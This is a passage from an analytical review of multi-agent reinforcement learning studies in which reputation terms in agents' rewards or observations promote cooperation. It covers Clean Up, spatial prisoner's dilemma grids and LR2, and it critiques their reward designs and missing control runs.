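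Anonymous groups did about 85% as much cleaning as identifiable groups and earned 80% as many points, so Hughes and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that anonymity "destroys" cooperation. One might expect anonymous groups to keep cleaning, because in this game a lone cleaner does better than a player in a group where everyone free rides.

Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they had cared what others thought of their cleaning. The average was 4.0 in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one. This supports the idea that concern for reputation made people clean more, but the experiment allows other explanations. Colours and bars changed together, so either could be responsible. Players could also fine a particular free rider more easily when everyone was identifiable. The same five people played together throughout, so they could reward or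 punish one another directly. Hughes and colleagues say they don't claim that reputation is necessarily what sustains human cooperation here.

### A penalty for falling behind

Each agent sees the part of the map around it and a measure of how much each player has cleaned recently. Its reward is its points from the game plus a reputation term:

reputation term = −α × (amount below the group average) − β × (amount above the group average)

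Only one part applies at a time. An agent that has cleaned less than average loses α in reward for each unit of the shortfall, and one that has cleaned more loses β for each unit of the excess. Each agent has its own fixed α, drawn from 2.4 to 3.0, and its own β, drawn from 0.16 to 0.20. The penalty for falling behind is therefore about 15 times the penalty for being equally far ahead. Hughes and colleagues interpret the first part as a dislike of having a worse reputation than others, and the second as a dislike of being exploited.

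The measure of recent cleaning is a running total that fades:

new level = 0.97 × old level + 1 if the agent cleaned on this step

An act of cleaning loses half its weight in an agent's reputation after about 23 steps of a 1,000-step episode, so an agent can't maintain a good reputation by cleaning only once.

The formula comes from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), where agents compared their payoffs rather than how much they cleaned. In Clean Up, those agents cooperated if they disliked earning more than others, a kind of guilt, but disliking earning less did not help. The reputation agents' main motive is also close to guilt, because players who clean less than the rest of their group usually eat more apples.

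The reputation term penalizes agents for departing from the average level of cleaning and doesn't reward cleaning itself. If nobody cleans, the average is zero and nobody is penalized, but the first agent to clean incurs the penalty β for being above average. This differs from the fixed bonus for good standing considered earlier, which can make cooperation worthwhile whatever others do. Here, exploration has to produce some cleaning before the term can penalize agents for cleaning less than average.

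Once there is some cleaning, the imbalance between α and β can push the standard up. Suppose an agent can't predict the group average exactly, and ignore for a moment the apples it gives up. Cleaning a little more saves it α per unit whenever it would have been below average and costs it β per unit whenever it would have been above. It should therefore clean more until it is above average

α / (α + β) = 2.7 / 2.88 ≈ 94%

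of the time. Five agents can't all be above average at once, so each agent's attempt to stay ahead raises the standard for the others. This continues until the lost apples outweigh the penalties avoided.

### How strong the desire is

Hughes and colleagues report that, by the end of training, the penalties are much smaller than the reward from the game. They conclude that the term mainly helps agents discover cleaning while they learn. But the penalties could also be small because agents keep cleaning to avoid them, just as a speeding fine raises little money if it deters almost everyone. In that case, agents might stop cleaning without the term. A better test would be to remove the term after training, let the agents continue learning, and see whether they still clean. The paper doesn't report such a run.

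The published numbers are also hard to reconcile with small penalties. Identifiable groups of agents clean for 422 steps in total per episode, so the average level of recent cleaning is about 2.8. An agent that never cleans would lose 2.7 × 2.8, or about 7.6, per step, while the average agent earns about 0.12 points per step from the game. Even if all five agents cleaned equally often in a strict rotation, one step at a time, each would lose about 0.37 per step, three times what it earns. Perhaps the agents compare themselves only with players they can see, or the program rescales the term in a way the paper doesn't describe. Without knowing which, we can't tell whether the desire for reputation has a small influence or outweighs everything else in the game.

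### Similar results, with different degrees of turn-taking

Hughes and colleagues trained two separate populations of 120 agents, one for each condition, and then tested each population in 24 groups of five:

| Average per group | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Points | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
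| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality score | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Human episodes were twice as long and apples grew under different settings, so the totals for people and agents aren't comparable. The effect of identifiability can still be compared, and it was much larger for agents, which cleaned 41% more and earned 78% more when identifiable.

The turn-taking score depends on the order in which players enter the river. It is 0 if one player takes every turn and 1 if all five rotate perfectly. The territoriality score is 0 if everyone uses the same parts of the river and 1 if no two players' areas overlap. Identifiability raised turn-taking and lowered territoriality in both people and agents, and Hughes and colleagues count this as a second success for the model.

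The evidence that people took turns is weak. If each turn went to one of the five players at random, the expected score would be 0.59, between the two human scores. If only four players ever cleaned, again in random order, the expected score would be 0.51. The rise from 0.58 to 0.62 could therefore mean that more people joined in, without anyone waiting for a turn. The identifiable agents scored 0.75, which is more rotation than chance would produce.

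The reward may explain some of that rotation. An agent that leaves the river soon falls behind the average as its past cleaning fades, and the growing penalty gives it a reason to return. Hughes and colleagues offer another explanation, that turn-taking is easier to learn than dividing up the river. When a cleaner comes back to the orchard, the others can learn that apples will run short unless somebody replaces it. Five agents exploring at random, however, are unlikely to stay in five separate territories. Training agents with a longer or shorter memory for past cleaning would show how much the reward contributes to the rotation.

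Groups that took turns more also earned more, among both people and agents. Turn-taking statistically accounted for 29% of the effect of identifiability on people's points and 47% of its effect on agents' points. But nobody varied turn-taking independently, so having more willing cleaners might have raised both turn-taking and points.

People and agents also acquired their behaviour differently. Human groups showed no significant improvement between their first and last episodes in either condition, so they probably already had their response to being watched before the experiment. Each agent learned from 100 million steps of experience in only one condition. The model therefore doesn't explain how the same person's behaviour changes when names are no longer shown.

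### What anonymity changes for the agents

The two papers report identical results but describe the agents' anonymous condition differently. McKee and colleagues write that agents received no information about cleaning by players more than nine squares away, while Hughes and colleagues write that the information contained substantial noise.

Anonymity changes the reward as well as the observation, because the program calculates the reputation term from the same information. With a limited range, an agent in the orchard might not register cleaning at the far end of the river. The average it had to match would then look low, and it could free-ride with little or no penalty. With noise, the penalty would vary for reasons unrelated to the agent's own conduct, so the agent would find it harder to learn that cleaning reduces the penalty.

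The reputation term doesn't depend on the other players' identities either. It uses only the agent's own cleaning and the group average, so swapping two other players' records would leave the reward unchanged. Hughes and colleagues argue that earlier models, including the one based on inequity aversion, wouldn't predict an effect of anonymity because they don't depend on identities, but this argument applies equally to the reputation term. The earlier agents might also stop cooperating if an experimenter corrupted the payoff information their guilt depends on.

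An experiment with people could test this part of the model by making all players look the same and showing the group's average cleaning on a single bar. The reputation term would work as well as before, since it requires no other information. People who care about what others think of them personally would have less reason to clean, because nobody could tell who was cleaning less than the rest.

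### The missing runs

To separate the two placements, an experimenter has to vary what agents observe and how the program calculates their reward independently. The published comparison changes both together:

| Reputation term | Agents observe accurate records | Agents observe corrupted records |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from accurate records | Identifiable condition | Not reported |
| Calculated from corrupted records | Not reported | Anonymous condition |
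| Absent | Not reported | Not reported |

Filling in the top row would show how much the observation matters when the reward is accurate. The agents might clean just as much with corrupted records, because they could still learn from the accurate penalty not to free ride. Filling in the left column would show what the desire for reputation adds when everyone can see who cleans. Without that desire, agents might still clean to avoid fines, in which case observed reputation would be enough to keep them cleaning.

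The nearest evidence comes from the 2018 study, in which agents whose reward was the game's payoffs alone, with no social term, failed to cooperate in Clean Up. But those agents had no records of each other's cleaning, so the study doesn't show what effect such records would have had.

Another test would need no new training. Once agents stop learning, their reward can't affect what they do, so an experimenter could corrupt only the identifiable agents' observations. An immediate drop in cleaning would show that their behaviour depends on the records they see, although some of the drop might occur because the inputs are unfamiliar. Hughes and colleagues tested each population only in the condition it had trained in.

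None of these controls would explain where the desire comes from. McKee and colleagues explicitly assume that reputation acts as an internal reward, and the agents also start with a measure that bases reputation on cleaning. The later paper's justification is that generous people may attract benefits from others who want to keep them in the group, or may advertise their quality as partners. But agents in Clean Up can't choose their partners, and the program draws each training group at random, so a good reputation never brings these benefits.

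Hughes and colleagues mention a 2019 experiment by Wang and colleagues that let built-in motivations evolve in learning agents. Altruistic motivations did not evolve when an agent's fitness depended only on its own rewards, but they could when the fitness of group members was linked. A similar experiment could let the reputation term evolve in a version of Clean Up where players choose their groups, to test whether the benefits of being chosen are enough to produce a desire for reputation.

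## Reputation added to the payoffs of agents on a grid

The Clean Up agents had a reputation term in their reward and also saw one another's records. In many studies that borrow their methods from statistical physics, the reward contains a similar term but the agents do not see anyone's reputation. The agents sit on a square grid whose edges wrap around, so each has four neighbours, and they play a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game with those neighbours in every round. Each agent's reputation is an image score with more than two levels, which rises when the agent cooperates and falls when it defects, whoever its neighbours are.

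An agent usually observes only its own previous action, as in the model of Li and colleagues, so it can't discriminate between good and bad neighbours. Zheng and colleagues criticize this restriction because people also watch those around them. Even with more information, an agent couldn't help a good neighbour and refuse a bad one, because it takes the same action towards all its neighbours in a round.

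### Paying agents for their own record

Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule to improve structured cooperation*, trained Q-learners on a weighted average of payoff and reputation:

reward = (1 − β) × game payoff / 4b + β × reputation / 100

The game is the weak prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where defecting against a cooperator earns b instead of 1, so an agent can earn at most 4b in a round. Reputation ranges from 0 to 100 and changes by one point each round. Here β is a share of the reward, whereas earlier it was a fixed bonus.

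Cooperation rose with β at every value of b that Du and colleagues tried. In one set of runs with b = 1.05, cooperation stayed low at β = 0. At β = 0.5, cooperators formed larger clusters, with compact pockets of defectors among them. At β = 1, only scattered defectors remained. This was guaranteed, because the reward then excludes the game payoff, and an agent would cooperate even if all four of its neighbors always defected.

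How large must β be for cooperation to pay whatever the neighbours do? Defecting gains b − 1 for each neighbour that cooperates, so the temptation is greatest when all four do. (When none does, both actions earn 0 in this game, and any β above 0 favours cooperation.) With four cooperating neighbours and b = 1.05, the rescaled payoff is 1 for defecting and 0.952 for cooperating. An agent that always cooperates ends up with a reputation of 100, and one that always defects ends up with 0. Always cooperating is therefore better in the long run if

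β > 0.048 × (1 − β)

which holds for any β above about 0.045.

But the agent has a third option. Starting from a reputation of 100, it can defect, fall to 99, and cooperate its way back to 100 in the next round. Each defection then costs it a single point of reputation for a single round, so constant cooperation is best only if

0.01β > 0.048 × (1 − β)

which requires β above 0.83. At b = 1.5, it requires β above 0.97. An agent that remembers only its last action has all the information it needs to alternate.

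The simulated agents cooperated at much lower weights than this. With β = 0.3, b = 1.05 and a learning rate of 0.1, cooperators filled most of the grid, possibly because the agents relied on outdated estimates. While an agent cooperates, its reputation climbs and raises its estimate of cooperation's value. With an exploration rate of 0.01, it tries defection only about once in 200 rounds, so its estimate of defection's value may date from when its reputation was worse. The agent then attributes to its present action a reputation it built over many rounds. This would fit the finding that reputation had less effect at higher learning rates, since each trial of defection then corrects more of the old estimate.

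Du and colleagues also report that the effect disappears when the learning rate is close to 0 or the discount factor is close to 1. They illustrate these limits with a learning rate of exactly 0, at which agents learn nothing, and a discount factor of exactly 1, at which the sum of future rewards is infinite and the Q-values have no finite values to converge to. The second case is therefore weak evidence about very patient agents.

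Rewarding agents for the level of their reputation changes the game they are learning because, as explained earlier, that reward isn't potential-based. The payoff matrix stays the same, but agents give up less reward when they cooperate. The paper nevertheless describes the design as standard reward shaping that guides learning without changing the underlying game.

### A subsidy for cooperating

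The reputation term in this model is a subsidy for cooperating, because an agent's return for its reputation comes from the reward formula. In indirect reciprocity, the return would come from other agents, who would treat the agent better because of its reputation. We can tell the two apart by asking whether any agent would choose differently if its neighbours had different reputations, and here none would.

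The study by Li and colleagues shows how much a subsidy can differ from reciprocity. Their reward is the one above multiplied by 4b, which doesn't affect the choice between actions, so their weight θ has the same role as β. They also changed the rule for updating reputation. An agent with a reputation below 50 gains δ points for cooperating and loses one for defecting, while an agent at 50 or above gains one for cooperating and loses δ for defecting.

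With δ = 3 and b = 1.5, most agents defected at θ = 0.1 and nearly all cooperated at θ = 0.9. At θ = 0.6, cooperation levelled off at about 60%, and cooperators and defectors alternated in a chessboard pattern.

Li and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the two actions within a single round. Cooperating leaves an agent's reputation δ + 1 = 4 points higher than defecting would. At θ = 0.6, this difference adds 0.144 to the agent's reward, while defecting adds 0.2 for each cooperating neighbour. Cooperation is therefore better only if fewer than 0.144 / 0.2 = 0.72 neighbours cooperate, meaning that none do. At θ = 0.9 the limit is 4.32, and since an agent has only four neighbours, cooperation is always better.

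On this chessboard, the agents with the best reputations receive almost no help. About 97% of cooperators' neighbours were defectors, and 87% of the neighbours of high-reputation cooperators were defectors with low reputations. Help therefore goes to agents with bad records, the opposite of what indirect reciprocity would produce.

The training reward hides this. On a perfect chessboard, with reputations at their limits, the rewards at θ = 0.6 give the opposite impression to the payoffs:

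| | Game payoff | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator among four defectors | 0 | 3.6 |
| Defector among four cooperators | 6 | 2.4 |
| Everyone, if all cooperate | 4 | 5.2 |

The exploited agents are better off than the agents exploiting them when measured by training reward. Even when all agents cooperate, their training reward is 30% higher than their game payoff. A study that reported average reward as welfare would count the reputation bonus as if the agents had produced it.

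*Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) measures welfare as the population's total payoff minus whatever an outside institution spends on incentives. In one of its models, in which players copy successful strategies, each unit the institution spends raises a cooperator's payoff by only 0.7. Welfare was highest when the rewards were just large enough to produce about 50% cooperation. On the grid, the bonus is only a training signal that nobody has to fund, so the game payoff is the right measure of welfare. If a platform paid its users for good ratings, the welfare measure would have to subtract those payments.

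### Reputation that sets the exploration rate

In the model of Li and colleagues, reputation also determines how often an agent tries a random action:

exploration rate = 0.02 ^ (1 + tanh(η × reputation gap))

The gap is the agent's reputation minus its neighbours' average, divided by 100. If η is positive, agents with worse reputations than their neighbours explore more. At η = 1, the exploration rate ranges from 0.1% for an agent with a reputation of 100 among neighbours at 0 to 39% for an agent at 0 among neighbours at 100.

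Positive values of η raised cooperation and negative ones lowered it. Li and colleagues ran the right control for the subsidy by setting θ = 0, which removes reputation from the reward, and the effect of η remained. They also found that, at θ = 0, combining η = 1 with δ > 1 did better than either alone. In this control, δ can affect cooperation only by changing who explores, because with fixed exploration reputation no longer enters the agents' learning or choices.

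Some of the additional cooperation may be random rather than learned. Half of all exploratory moves are cooperative, so a defector that explores 39% of the time cooperates in about 20% of rounds by chance. If half the grid always cooperates and the other half does so 20% of the time, total cooperation is 60%, the level at which cooperation settled when θ = 0.6. Li and colleagues also attribute the excess over 50% to exploring defectors, together with the fast recovery of reputation under δ = 3. Switching off exploration at the end of training and measuring the remaining cooperation would show how much of it was learned.

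Here, neighbours' reputations affect an agent's behaviour only by changing how random it is. Neighbours with good reputations make a defector more likely to cooperate, but they also make a cooperator more likely to defect, so this isn't reciprocity either.

### Counting the neighbours' payoffs

In *Emergence of cooperation*, reputation sets how far an agent counts its neighbours' payoffs as its own:

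reward = (1 − R) × own payoff + R × neighbours' average payoff

R is the average reputation of the agent's four neighbours, from 0 to 1. (In the paper's introduction, the weighting depends on the agent's own reputation, but the formula uses the neighbours'.) Agents play a donation game in which a player who helps loses b and the other player gains 1 + b. An agent's payoff is its average over four games.

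Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by b and raises its neighbours' average payoff by (1 + b)/4. It increases the reward if

R × (1 + b)/4 > (1 − R) × b

or R > 4b / (1 + 5b). At b = 0.42, R must be above 0.54. If cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors 0, an agent should cooperate when at least three of its neighbours do. When all four have a perfect reputation, the agent's own payoff drops out of its reward, so cooperating costs it nothing.

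Every population could reach full cooperation up to b = 0.42, where the benefit is 3.4 times the cost. At b = 0.47, runs with identical settings reached either about 80% cooperation or complete defection, depending on whether a cluster of cooperators survived the early rounds and grew.

The paper concludes that reputation can promote cooperation without directly rewarding it. Yet the formula makes agents altruistic wherever their neighbours have good reputations, so they lose less reward by cooperating, just as they would with a subsidy. An agent does benefit from its own good reputation, because its neighbours then learn from a reward that gives more weight to the payoffs of those around them, including that agent's. Of the four grid models, this one comes closest to indirect reciprocity, but the program adjusts the rewards, and the agents can't see reputations or decide how to respond to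 them.

The agents see how many of the five agents in their neighbourhood, including themselves, cooperated in the last round. In the successful runs at b = 0.45, they learned to cooperate when at least two had cooperated. Since the neighbours never change, this is a form of direct reciprocity. Giving every agent the same fixed R, say 0.55, would show whether reputation has any effect beyond that of a constant concern for one's neighbours. Setting the maximum reputation to zero would turn the model into ordinary Q-learning, but the paper's text gives no cooperation level for that case.

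### Reputation in a public goods game

Xie and Szolnoki (2025), in *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol*, put reputation in two places. Each agent organizes a group made up of itself and its four neighbours, so it belongs to five groups. Cooperators pay into each group's pool, which the program multiplies by r and divides equally among the five members. They pay more into a group if its organizer has a better reputation than the other members and if more of the members cooperate. Reputation, from 1 to 10, also enters the reward directly:

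reward = (1 − η) × game payoff + η × reputation

Here, η is a weight on reputation and is unrelated to exploration. The agents use double Q-learning, which keeps two Q-tables. An agent selects the best next action with one table and takes its value from the other, because an agent with a single table tends to select actions whose values it overestimates. At low values of r, these agents cooperated more than ordinary Q-learners did.

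The contribution rule resembles reciprocity in that a good reputation attracts money from others, but the agents don't choose how much to contribute, and a calculation suggests that they gain nothing from attracting more. Suppose everyone cooperates, r = 2, and all reputations are 10. Each agent earns 1 from each of its five groups. If one agent's reputation falls to 8, it earns only 0.83 from its own group but 1.04 from each neighbour's group, because the neighbours' reputations are now relatively higher, so its total is still 5.

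Xie and Szolnoki's control is consistent with this result. At η = 0 and r = 2, reputation still influenced contributions, but the population defected. High cooperation required η above 0.22 and reputations that changed quickly enough in response to conduct.

The size of the subsidy roughly predicts that threshold. With the reputation sensitivity they used in most runs, the update amounts to

new reputation = 0.8 × old reputation + 2 if the agent cooperated

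within the limits of 1 and 10. If everyone else cooperates, defecting raises an agent's payoff from 5 to 6.4. Cooperating instead adds 2 points of reputation from the next round, and the gain then shrinks by a fifth each round. At the discount factor of 0.9 that Xie and Szolnoki used, it is worth 6.4 points in total. Cooperation therefore pays if 6.4η > 1.4(1 − η), or η above about 0.18. The agents' average Q-values favoured defection at η = 0.1 and cooperation at η = 0.2.

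They also varied how strongly an agent's reputation responds to its actions. When reputation barely changed, cooperation stayed low at r = 2, however much weight reputation had in the reward. This is a useful control because it keeps the reputation bonus and removes only its connection to what the agent does.

| Study | Where reputation enters | What an agent observes | Result without reputation in the reward |
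|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Own reputation in the reward | Its last action | Low cooperation |
| Li and colleagues | Own reputation in the reward, and its gap from the neighbours' in the exploration rate | Its last action | Exploration effect remains |
| *Emergence of cooperation* | Neighbours' reputation in the weight on their payoffs | Number of cooperators nearby | No level given in the text |
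| Xie and Szolnoki | Own reputation in the reward, and the organizer's in the size of contributions | Its last action | Defection at r = 2 |

### What fixed neighbours contribute

A grid can support some cooperation without reputation. In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Q-learners on a full grid settled into a mixture of cooperation and defection, even with temptations to defect that quickly eliminate cooperators among agents that imitate each other. The effect of reputation is therefore the increase in cooperation over runs in which reputation has no weight in the payoffs.

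Those runs don't show whether reputation needs the grid. Cooperators that cluster together mostly help one another, an advantage known as network reciprocity. Du and colleagues credit reputation with strengthening it. Xie and Szolnoki argue that it is practically absent from their own model, because an agent's Q-table takes no account of its neighbours' actions. But the Q-tables of Du and colleagues don't either, and Szolnoki is an author of both papers. (Cooperators also cluster on the grid in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced LR2.)

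Xie and Szolnoki compare their simulations with a mean-field approximation, which ignores who is next to whom, and find close agreement. But the approximation takes the rates at which agents switch between cooperation and defection from the simulations. Once the level of cooperation is steady, equal numbers of agents must switch in each direction, so the approximation would agree with the simulations whether or not clusters mattered.

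A better test would give every agent four new neighbours each round, which would break up the clusters and end direct reciprocity while leaving the subsidy in place. The thresholds calculated above for a reward based on an agent's own reputation don't depend on meeting the same neighbours again, so a large enough subsidy should sustain cooperation among strangers too. In *Emergence of cooperation*, agents could no longer respond to the neighbours they are about to play, and cooperators would lose the clusters from which they spread.

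## Reputation as reward and as information in the same agents

The grid agents described above earned reward for their own reputations but couldn't see anyone else's. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tianyu Ren, Xuan Yao, Yang Li and Xiao-Jun Zeng introduced Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2) and used it to train agents that see reputations as well. They then trained the agents again without reputation in the reward.

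### One network to play and one to rate

Each agent has two small neural networks. The first, the dilemma policy, receives the agent's own reputation and those of its four neighbours, and outputs a probability of cooperating. The agent then takes the same action towards all four, as in the other grid models. The second, the evaluation policy, receives the neighbours' actions and the latest ratings, and rates each neighbour from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). An agent's reputation is a running average of the ratings it receives:

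new reputation = α × old reputation + (1 − α) × average of the four new ratings

No norm tells the agents how to rate, so the evaluation policy has to learn from the agent's own payoffs. An agent rates its neighbours, they adjust their behaviour, and the agent then compares what it gains from each of them with the average of the four. It also incurs a penalty for rating a neighbour differently from the way others rate that neighbour. A small penalty produced the most cooperation. (As printed, the formula adds up the four differences from the average, which always sum to zero. That would leave only the penalty to learn from, so the program presumably treats each neighbour separately.)

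The dilemma policy learns from

reward = game payoff × [β + (1 − β) × own reputation]

With β = 0.5, an agent with a reputation of 1 learns from its full payoff, and an agent with a reputation of 0 learns from half of it. With β = 1, reputation does not affect the reward, and agents can only observe it.

Ren and colleagues placed 400 agents on the grid and trained them for 10,000 episodes of 20 rounds. Each episode started with random actions and reputations. The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the probability of cooperating directly instead of keeping a table of values. A PPO agent predicts how much reward it will collect, then makes an action more likely if it turns out better than predicted and less likely if it turns out worse. PPO limits how far one update can change the policy. The agent also adds up rewards over several rounds instead of looking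 one step ahead. Ren and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and reported cooperation levels averaged over the last ten episodes.

### Taking reputation out of the reward

In all the games, mutual cooperation gives each player R = 1 and mutual defection gives P = 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. In the prisoner's dilemma, T is above 1 and S is below 0. The snowdrift game, which has the same structure as chicken, has T above 1 and S above 0. The stag hunt has T below 1 and S below 0.

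These are the cooperation levels that Ren and colleagues report after training:

| Game | T | S | No reputation | Reputation observed only (β = 1) | Reputation observed and in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.3 | −0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Snowdrift | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Snowdrift | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
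| Stag hunt | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Stag hunt | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In five of the six games, observing reputations was enough for at least 95% cooperation, and adding them to the reward raised cooperation by at most five percentage points. In the harder prisoner's dilemma, observing reputations had no effect, and almost all of the increase in cooperation came from adding them to the reward. Ren and colleagues also varied T and S over a wide range, and the region with high cooperation was much smaller when agents could only observe reputations.

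Both prisoner's dilemmas are donation games in a different notation, with b = T and c = −S. The easier one has a benefit-to-cost ratio of 11 and the harder one 4.3. Anastassacos and colleagues' Q-learners also cooperated much more at a ratio of 10 than at 5. But Geng and colleagues' learners, which could treat each partner differently, reached cooperation at 5 by observation alone. Agents on the grid can't treat partners differently, so the 0.00 here doesn't mean observed reputation can't work at such ratios.

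The agents in the column without reputation still see their neighbours' past actions, which work like a simple image score, as they did in the partner-choice experiments. The agents with β = 1 differ in that they see their own reputation, their ratings summarize more than one round, and they learn how to rate. The rise from 0.00 to 0.95 in the easier dilemma could come from any of these differences. Since the neighbours never change, some of it could also come from direct reciprocity.

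### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

The reward formula is not potential-based, so it can change the game's equilibria. To see whether it does, take the harder prisoner's dilemma with β = 0.5. In similar games, with S = −0.33 and T between 1.30 and 1.37, cooperators ended training with an average reputation of around 0.75 even at the highest T, and defectors stayed below 0.1. With reputations of 0.75 and 0.1, a cooperator learns from 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 of its payoff and a defector from 0.55 of its payoff:

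| | Game payoff | Reward the agent learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (R) | 1 | 0.875 |
| Lone defector (T) | 1.3 | 0.715 |
| Both defect (P) | 0 | 0 |
| Lone cooperator (S) | −0.3 | −0.26 |

Defecting against a cooperator used to earn 0.3 more than cooperating, and now it earns 0.16 less. Against a defector, defecting is still better. The agents are therefore learning in a stag hunt, where cooperation is the better choice if at least three of the four neighbours cooperate.

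The table assumes that reputations have settled. For the agents of Du and colleagues, a single defection lowered reputation so little that alternating between defection and cooperation could be worthwhile. Here, with α = 0.5, the value in LR2's released code, an agent surrounded by cooperators averages 0.81 per neighbour if it alternates and 0.875 if it always cooperates.

The paper doesn't give the β behind the main comparison, but an appendix reports cooperation at three values. The middle column below is calculated with the same two reputations and S = −0.33, the value in the paper's other runs at these temptations:

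| β | Cooperating neighbours needed for cooperation to pay | Cooperation at T = 1.30 | Cooperation at T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | Doesn't pay even with 4 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

At β = 0.7 the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation mostly disappears. At β = 0.6 it is a stag hunt in which a single defecting neighbour makes defection the better choice. The 0.98 in the main comparison fits β = 0.5 better than 0.6. The calculation is rough because the reputations would also change with β, but it puts the three values in the right order and identifies where cooperation collapses.

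The 0.98 therefore doesn't show that reputation gave selfish agents a reason to cooperate. Agents that only observed reputations faced the original dilemma and failed. The agents that succeeded were learning from rewards under which mutual cooperation is stable even if nobody looks at a reputation. An agent that cared only about its game payoff would still earn 1.3 instead of 1 by defecting against any of them. Their cooperation does earn each pair game payoffs of 1 instead of 0, which may be all a designer wants.

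Ren and colleagues mixed in some agents of roughly this kind, which put the game payoff ahead of reputation. At T = 1.30, replacing 10% of the population with them reduced cooperation from 0.82 to 0.35, and replacing 30% reduced it to zero. A drop like this is expected in a stag hunt that needs four cooperating neighbours. If 10% of agents defect at random positions, only 0.9⁴ = 66% of agents have no defector next to them, and if 30% defect, only 24% do. The other agents' responses to bad reputations were evidently not enough to keep the selfish agents cooperating.

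Universal defection is also stable in a stag hunt, so the change of game doesn't fully explain the cooperation. When half the agents cooperate, as at the start of an episode, an agent has two cooperating neighbours on average, but it needs three for cooperation to yield a higher reward than defection. Rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 again, the new payoffs are T = 0.82 and S = −0.30, similar to those in the second stag hunt that Ren and colleagues tested. In that game, agents without reputation cooperated 28% of the time and agents that observed reputations 99% of the time. The reward may therefore have made cooperation stable, and observation may have helped the agents to reach it. Exploration also mattered, since cooperation at T = 1.30 fell from 0.82 to 0.16 without the bonus that PPO agents received for varying their actions.

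### Clusters and strangers

Ren and colleagues attribute cooperation partly to clusters of cooperators, which formed on the grid and then spread. Their appendix includes a version of the test suggested above for the other grid models, replacing fixed neighbours with well-mixed populations. With four opponents per round and T = 1.37, cooperation was 0.98 in the well-mixed population, compared with only 0.15 on the grid. So LR2 doesn't need clusters, and the grid made cooperation harder at this level of temptation.

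With eight opponents, cooperation fell to zero in the well-mixed population and almost to zero on a grid with eight neighbours. The new payoffs don't explain this drop, because the share of opponents that must cooperate is about the same whether there are four or eight. The method works only in small groups, at least with the settings Ren and colleagues used.

### Fixed norms in place of learned ratings

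Ren and colleagues also replaced the learned ratings with the four standard norms and concluded that predefined norms don't foster cooperation among learners on a grid. Stern judging, the most successful norm in the experiments with observed reputation, produced no cooperation.

The reason may be that each agent treats all its neighbours alike. Suppose a share g of them have good reputations. If the agent cooperates, stern judging approves of what it does to the good ones and condemns what it does to the bad ones, so its average rating is g. If it defects, its average rating is 1 − g. When half the neighbours are good, both actions earn the same rating, and a reward based on reputation can't favour either. The other norms can be compared in the same way:

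| How agents get their ratings | Rating for cooperating minus rating for defecting | Cooperation at T = 1.30 | Cooperation at T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 2g − 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shunning | g | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Simple standing | g | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Image scoring | 1 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Learned (LR2) | About 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

Shunning and simple standing start with the same gap, but under shunning bad ratings spread, so g falls and the gap closes.

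The results don't support the paper's conclusion that LR2 consistently does better than fixed norms. Image scoring comes within five percentage points of LR2 at every temptation value, and simple standing produces more than twice as much cooperation as LR2 at T = 1.37. (These LR2 figures match those for β = 0.6. LR2 reached 0.92 at β = 0.5, but the appendix has no runs of the norms at that value.) LR2 agents also learn a rule that looks much like image scoring, rating cooperators high and defectors very low. Their advantage over agents with a fixed norm is that they learn this rule without being given it.

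Image scoring's usual flaw does less harm here, presumably because the reward formula discourages defection directly and nobody has to refuse anyone.

### Why the zero point matters

Multiplying a payoff by reputation has an effect that adding a bonus doesn't have. If we add a constant d to every payoff in the game, the prisoner's dilemma stays the same for a selfish agent that always plays four games a round. But LR2 multiplies the constant too, so each game now carries an extra reward of

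d × [β + (1 − β) × own reputation]

For a positive d, this includes an ordinary bonus for good reputation. For a negative d, it includes a penalty. With β = 0.5 and the same two reputations as before, the harder prisoner's dilemma becomes a different game each time:

| Added to every payoff | Both cooperate | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Both defect | Game the agents learn in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
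| −1 | 0 | 0.17 | −1.14 | −0.55 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 | −0.26 | 0 | Stag hunt |
| +1 | 1.75 | 1.27 | 0.61 | 0.55 | No dilemma, since cooperating is always better |

Ren and colleagues set P = 0 by convention, to make different games easy to compare. In LR2 this means that a good reputation is worthless among defectors, because it multiplies a payoff of zero. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a good reputation makes a lone cooperator even worse off, because it magnifies the loss. With a reputation of 0.1 the lone cooperator would lose 0.165, and with 0.75 it loses 0.26.

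It isn't certain that all the published results come from this formula. Lin and colleagues report that LR2's released code uses a different one by default:

reward = game payoff + 4 × own reputation

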